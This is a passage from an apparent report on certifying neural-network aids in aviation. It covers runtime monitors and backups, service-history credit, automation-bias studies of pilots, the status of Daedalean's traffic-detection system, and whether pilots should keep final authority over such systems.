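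Still, the sign classifier could have the same problem. Its two networks used different simulators, but both data sets followed one list of requirements, which includes morning, afternoon, dawn and dusk but not night. A second team working from that list would repeat the omission however carefully it kept its data separate. The two networks should therefore also have separate lists of conditions, written by different people, which takes little work compared with building a second network.

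### Where containment works and where it fails

ASTM offers a useful test of whether a monitor and backup are enough. For each condition in which the aircraft may operate, the designer checks whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour and whether a backup can take over and keep the aircraft safe. The system may operate only in conditions that meet both requirements.

| Function | What the monitor checks | Safe alternative |
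|---|---|---|
| Keeping a cargo drone away from populated areas | Position against a mapped boundary | End the flight |
| Keeping a low-flying fighter off the ground | Flight path against the terrain | Automatic pull-up |
| Landing aid, 150 metres up | Satellite position | Go around |
| Landing aid, last seconds before touchdown | Satellite position, but too late to act | None |
| Steering along the runway after touchdown | Agreement between three camera networks | None in the design by Paul and colleagues |

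The German Aerospace Center studied the cargo drone, and the US Air Force has fitted its F-16s with the automatic pull-up. The pilot's role in the F-16 corresponds to the role the network would have in the landing aid. The ground-avoidance system only has to detect that the aircraft is about to hit a hillside, regardless of why the pilot is flying towards it.

This independence is harder to get for vision. A monitor that checks whether the network has found the right runway needs another way to locate the runway. If the monitor uses a camera, glare or fog can defeat both it and the network. If it uses a satellite receiver, the receiver can be much less accurate than a guidance system, because the monitor only has to notice large errors and a go-around doesn't require the runway's position. This matters because a receiver accurate enough to land the aircraft by itself might leave no need for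 the network. But a maker may want the network most at airfields where satellite signals are unreliable, and the monitor would be unavailable there.

Even a perfect monitor cannot prevent an accident if an error occurs too close to the ground for the backup to correct it. Suppose the backup needs three seconds to stop the descent. If dangerous errors are equally likely throughout the last minute of the approach, about one in 20 will come too late for a go-around. With one dangerous error per 1,000 approaches, one approach in 20,000 would have an uncorrectable error, which is 50,000 times the catastrophic ceiling. The monitor would reduce the landing aid's risk by a factor of 20, but meeting the ceiling would require a factor of a million.

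To close that gap, the backup would have to finish the landing instead of abandoning it. Airliners that land automatically in fog have several conventional guidance channels, so if one fails, the others can complete the landing. The landing aid could use such equipment as its backup at airports that have it, but the network adds the least there. At other airports, the backup would have to be another network using images of the same runway.

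## What records of advisory use and experiments with pilots can show

During the landing aid's years of safe use, the pilot was both monitor and backup. The service record therefore shows how well the pilot and the aid did together, and it is hard to work out from it how well the aid would do alone. This limits how far the maker can rely on the record if the aid has no suitable automatic backup.

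### What changes when the pilot leaves

Suppose the network gives a dangerous cue on one approach in 10,000, and an accident follows unless the pilot catches it. Pilots catch 99 of every 100. With one approach per flight hour, the calculation is the same as for an automatic monitor:

accident rate = rate of dangerous errors × share that pilots miss = 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in a million per flight hour

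A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 500 hours a year would get 50 dangerous cues a year and have one accident every two years. If the same network steered the aircraft, with the same error rate and nobody to catch its errors, the fleet would have 50 accidents a year.

The accident rate with pilots is already 1,000 times the catastrophic ceiling. Yet the fleet has a 61% chance of no accidents in its first year, so the maker could easily have a clean record to show the regulator. Even a longer record, with enough accidents to measure the rate well, would not show how good the network is. Each row of the next table gives the same rate of one accident in a million hours with pilots flying.

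| Share of dangerous errors that pilots catch | Network's dangerous errors | Accidents a year without pilots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million approaches | 0.5 |
| 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 5 |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 500 |

So the better the pilots are at catching errors, the worse the network could be without anyone finding out from the accident record.

Removing the pilot also prevents the accidents that pilots cause by themselves. If pilots flying by hand crashed once in a million approaches, the fleet would avoid one such crash every two years, a small gain compared with 50 new crashes. If the network made a dangerous error only once in 10 million approaches, automation would prevent more crashes than it caused.

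### Errors that nobody writes down

A maker could learn much more from the 50 dangerous cues than from the accidents, but only if someone records them. Pilots may not report the wrong cues they ignore, and they never see some of the others. If a pilot looks at the display for one second in every five, a wrong cue that lasts half a second has a 70% chance of appearing and disappearing between glances. A cue that lasts two seconds, long enough in the earlier example to steer the aircraft off course, has a 40% chance.

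Other errors do no harm because of where they happen. If the cue is 8 metres off the centreline of a runway 60 metres wide, a pilot who follows it still lands on the runway and has nothing to report. The same error on a strip 15 metres wide would put the aircraft on the grass.

Missed detections are the hardest errors to find in records of advisory use. If a traffic-detection system fails to see a glider, and the pilot doesn't see it either, the two aircraft will nearly always pass safely by chance, and nobody on board will know that the system failed. Most aircraft never come close to a mid-air collision, so even a system that detected nothing could operate for years without one.

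The landing aid's maker needs to store the camera images as well as the network's estimates, because engineers can't relabel an image they no longer have. At 360 images per approach and a megabyte per image, the fleet would produce about 180 terabytes a year, which a company can afford to keep. The log should also include the software version, the aircraft's path, and the pilot's control movements, so that engineers can see whether the pilot began to follow a wrong cue before correcting for it.

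### The service-history rules

Section 12.3 of DO-178C, on alternative methods, allows some credit for a product's service history if the applicant shows that it provides safety equivalent to the objectives it replaces. The applicant must show that the past conditions of use are relevant to the new ones, that the software version was stable and controlled, and that users reported problems reliably. The record must also be long enough for the severity of the failure condition, and a catastrophic one requires more hours than any fleet will fly.

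The relevance of advisory records depends on how the software is used as well as where the aircraft flies. The landing aid might be used at the same airports in the same weather after the change, but a pilot glances at its output occasionally, while an autopilot acts on all six estimates it produces each second. The pilot's catch rate also depends on the conditions. An average of 99% could mean that pilots caught all of 98 errors in clear weather and one of two in haze. If the maker used that average to predict performance in haze, it would underestimate the share of missed errors by a factor of 50.

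The stability condition is easier to meet in principle, since the network is frozen, but the maker will want to release improvements, and each new version starts its own service record. If the fleet's 500,000 hours were split equally among four versions, the latest would have only 125,000 hours, short of the 300,000 needed for the major ceiling. Steering also requires new software to turn the network's estimates into control movements, and that software has no service history.

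The landing aid's record is weakest in fault reporting. Crews report a blank display because it has obviously failed, but they rarely report a misplaced cue because it looks like any other cue and the equipment that drew it is working normally. Before the first flight, the maker would have to define how large an error counts as a fault and arrange for software to find such errors in the logs. Otherwise, it would be asking for credit under a rule that depends on complete reports when pilots were filing very few.

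### Collecting a better record

Both regulators expect makers to keep monitoring learned components after approval. The FAA would do this through its continuous operational safety programme, which already covers conventional equipment. The agency says that data from service can quickly show where a product falls short and how urgently the maker should correct it. EASA's equivalent is continuous safety assessment. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA wants learned systems to record data for that assessment, for monitoring whether people use the system safely, and for investigating accidents. Its 2025 proposal, according to Halldale, would also require organisations to keep traceable records of how the system performs against its targets.

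These programmes are meant to keep a product safe in its current role. A maker that wants the network to steer has to collect more data than they require, and the most direct way is a silent trial. The network runs on ordinary flights, but nobody sees its output and it has no connection to the controls. After each flight, the maker compares the network's estimates with the aircraft's measured position. New steering software can also run silently, calculating the commands it would have sent.

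A silent trial measures the network's performance without the pilot's help, and it can't mislead the pilot. It also seems to fit Level 0, the lowest of EASA's AI levels. If engineers can show that the equipment doesn't interfere with anything else, a wrong estimate has no effect on the flight. A maker could therefore run the trial in fog or at difficult airports, where it could not yet justify showing the pilot a cue.

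The pilot's path is a poor standard of correctness, because pilots also drift off the centreline. Neither a silent trial nor ordinary flight hours can show how errors would combine once the network steers. Simulation and flights with a safety pilot would have to test that.

For a displayed cue, the maker can compare an automatic check of the logs with pilots' reports to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the check finds 200 seriously wrong cues, pilots report 40, and 20 appear in both lists. The check found half of the errors that pilots reported, so it probably found about half of all errors, which puts the total near 400. Pilots reported about 10% of these, and about 180 appear in neither list. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. It assumes that the two ways of finding errors are independent, so if low sun makes both the pilot and the automatic check miss errors, the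 real total is higher.

Pilots may object to some of this recording. In Halldale, the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, says that pilots' data should be used only with their specific collective consent, and never to punish them or for commercial gain. It also wants the data to be used only within the scope of the system that the regulator originally certified. Taken literally, that would prevent the maker from using data from the cockpit cue to get approval for steering. The maker would do well to negotiate these terms before it installs the recorders.

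### How often people catch automation's errors

The 99% catch rate in the worked example was generous. Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid didn't alert them to it, and commission errors, in which they follow advice that other information contradicts.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was usually right, and the gauges always were. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it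 about 65% of the time, even though it contradicted their training and the gauges.

Professional pilots did no better in a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), *Automation Bias*. The researchers put 25 airline pilots in a simulator, where the automation mishandled instructions such as a change of altitude or heading. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures. The simulator also produced a false engine-fire message while the other engine indications stayed normal. Every pilot who got the message shut down the healthy engine, although they had said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Afterwards, about two-thirds remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared.

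That false memory can make service records less reliable, because a pilot may honestly misremember why a cue seemed right. Adding a second pilot did little to prevent these errors. In a 2001 follow-up study, Mosier and colleagues found that crews of two made about as many of them as pilots flying alone.

People also check less when an aid has been dependable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) compared an aid of constant reliability with one whose reliability varied. People caught 82% of the aid's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant. A long record of good performance by the landing cue could therefore make pilots worse at catching its next error.

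The next table puts these rates into the worked example, with 50 dangerous errors a year across the fleet.

| Share of errors caught | Where the share comes from | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Assumption in the worked example | 0.5 |
| 59% | Students, when the aid missed an event | 20.5 |
| 45% | Airline pilots, when the automation mishandled an instruction | 27.5 |
| 35% | Students, when the aid gave wrong advice | 32.5 |
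| 0% | Airline pilots, with the false fire message | 50 |

These results are a poor basis for predicting how pilots would perform with a landing aid. A pilot looking at a runway through the windscreen has a much more obvious contradiction to notice than a student watching gauges, and students in a laboratory have no lives at stake. But the aids in these experiments failed far more often than a certified product would, which should have kept the participants alert.

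Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found a similar result in experiments with air traffic controllers. An aid for predicting conflicts between aircraft improved controllers' performance when it worked, but when it missed a conflict, they were less likely to spot it than when they worked without the aid.

Better design may reduce the problem. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested AI support for choosing a diversion airport with 32 professional pilots. Some of the support was a finished recommendation, and some was a continuous flow of relevant information that left the reasoning to the pilot. The continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and they decided faster when they had both kinds. A landing aid could similarly show where its estimate disagrees with the satellite position, giving the pilot something specific to check.

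### When a human check justifies a lower grade

These results are relevant to the DAL because the FAA's assessments can give full credit for a crew's response to recognisable indications. In the false-fire case, the contradicting indications were visible and familiar, and the pilots still got it wrong. EASA told aviation authorities in September 2026 that placing a human in the loop is not enough, since people may trust a system too much or too little. EASA suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

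It helps to separate functions whose errors do little harm from those whose errors would do great harm if the pilot didn't catch them. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the Collins altitude function is at DAL D because it only makes recommendations and a pilot is always in the loop. But a poor choice of cruising altitude mostly wastes fuel, and controllers have to approve the change. If pilots accepted every recommendation without thinking, the altitude function's low grade would probably still be justified, but the landing cue's would not.

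Under EASA's approach, an organisation's AI tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but if people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. The same distinction would be useful in the cockpit. A pilot could make an independent check by glancing at the runway in clear weather, but not by glancing at a second display that uses the same camera as the tool.

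A maker that wants credit for the pilot's check should measure it. As with an automatic monitor, showing that pilots miss fewer than one wrong cue in 100 takes 300 planted errors with no misses. A pilot who faced 20 errors in an afternoon would soon expect them, so each session should contain at most one, after a long run of good cues. Three hundred simulator sessions are expensive but well within the budget of a certification project. The result would apply only to that display and those conditions, and a few misses would rule out the low grade.

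### The traffic-detection system that was due in 2026

An AI-based traffic-detection system was supposed to start supplying this kind of service record in 2026. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said the agency might certify the system early that year, with continuous safety assessment once it was in service. CAPA doesn't name the product, but it was most likely Daedalean's, because both regulators were then auditing it.

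AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, from the US pilots' organisation, describes an onboard camera that looks for gliders, birds, parachutes and other hazards, including aircraft that don't broadcast their position. The system alerts the pilot, who decides what to do. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) names two versions, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters, both intended for DAL C. So this purely advisory system was already intended for the highest level that EASA allows for learned components on aircraft.

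The avionics company Avidyne, which developed PilotEye with Daedalean, applied to the FAA in December 2021, with EASA reviewing the project at the same time, according to Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*. AIN's *AI and Sensors Set To Boost Situational Awareness* (2025) reports a separate application to EASA for helicopters. The expected approval date slipped from 2023, in an old Daedalean roadmap, to early 2025, in Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*. By June 2025, it had moved to the end of that year, and the system had passed two of four audits.

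The product does not appear to have been approved since. When the drone maker Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean in January, it announced no approval, although it describes Daedalean's technology as "certified" (Destinus, 2026). AVweb's September report on EASA's AI programme mentioned no approved traffic-detection system. The product therefore seems to have no service record in certified use.

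The system has more than 1,200 hours of test flying. Even if it had made no serious error in that time, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound on its failure rate of about 1 in 400 per hour, which is above the ceiling for minor failures. An approval would have had to rest on other evidence. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for neural networks in small aeroplanes, requires applicants to meet every applicable objective in the agency's 2021 guidance and includes no alternative based on hours flown.

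Daedalean (2023) advertised that the system tracked more than 95% of intruding aircraft, with less than one false detection an hour. If the system misses 5% of intruders and a pilot looking out of the window spots half of those, the pair misses 2.5%. Removing the pilot then only doubles the share of missed aircraft, compared with a hundredfold increase in accidents for the landing aid. A traffic-detection record is therefore better evidence of the tool's own performance than a landing-aid record, because pilots find runways easily but often miss small aircraft.

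False detections are more serious when the system controls the aircraft than when it advises a pilot. An advisory system that makes one false detection an hour briefly distracts the pilot. If the system instead turned the aircraft away each time, a fleet flying 500,000 hours a year could make up to 500,000 needless turns, some of them towards other traffic.

This transfer may happen outside passenger flying first. AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Acquires AI Pioneer Daedalean* (2025) reports that Destinus plans to give priority to uncrewed aircraft and sees uses for the technology in several of its own. Daedalean's old roadmap closely resembled the plan of this report's imaginary maker. It called for landing guidance at DAL C as a pilot's assistant in 2023, then an upgrade to DAL B in 2024 for direct control in emergency landings. That left about a year of advisory use. In that year, even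 a fleet of 1,000 aircraft could have shown only that the system met the ceiling for major failures, and only if pilots had noticed or logs had recorded every error. Daedalean's then chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, also told the journalist Alex Scerri that the company was "not there yet" on collecting such data for its own improvements.

### Who should have the last word

The ECA opposes moving a system like this from advice to control. In its comments to Halldale, it argues that humans must remain "the sole decision-making authority", with full oversight and ultimate responsibility. It warns against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority where safety is critical. Its main reason is that AI may fail without anyone realising. It says people can anticipate how a situation will develop, while a learned system at the edge of its ODD may stop giving answers or invent them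 without telling the user. The ECA also considers a system unsuitable if nobody can follow how it reaches its output.

Accidents with conventional automation give this some support. In 2008, faulty data led the flight control computers of a Qantas A330 to push its nose down twice in cruise. This injured more than 100 people, but the crew regained control and landed. The software had gone through aviation's most rigorous development process, but its designers had not foreseen the pattern of bad data that triggered the failure.

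The argument against relying on human authority is that the human may be wrong. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. One crew's collision-avoidance system told them to climb, but they followed a controller's instruction to descend, while the other crew descended as their own system instructed. The rules on which instruction took priority were unclear then. If both crews had obeyed their systems, the aircraft would very probably have missed each other. Being responsible for a decision doesn't make a person better at checking a system's answer, and a pilot with two seconds to judge that answer has little real authority over it.

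However, the ECA's position does not depend on pilots catching every error. It also wants regulators to hold AI to the same standards as any other system, and rejects the idea that the label "AI" could justify less control or understanding. On that view, the system must be sound even with a pilot present. This requirement fits the experiments well, and a regulator could adopt it without accepting that humans must always decide.

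The demand for sole authority is harder to defend as a permanent rule. It would rule out automatic emergency landings after the only pilot has collapsed, when a system that fails one time in 100 is far better than no pilot. For ordinary flights, the ECA has the better case at present, because no maker has yet shown how often its network would be wrong without a pilot. The rule is unlikely to constrain makers soon. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B until 2050. Makers cannot learn how good their networks are from accident counts alone, but if they start logging every estimate now, they could have a decade of useful data by 2035.
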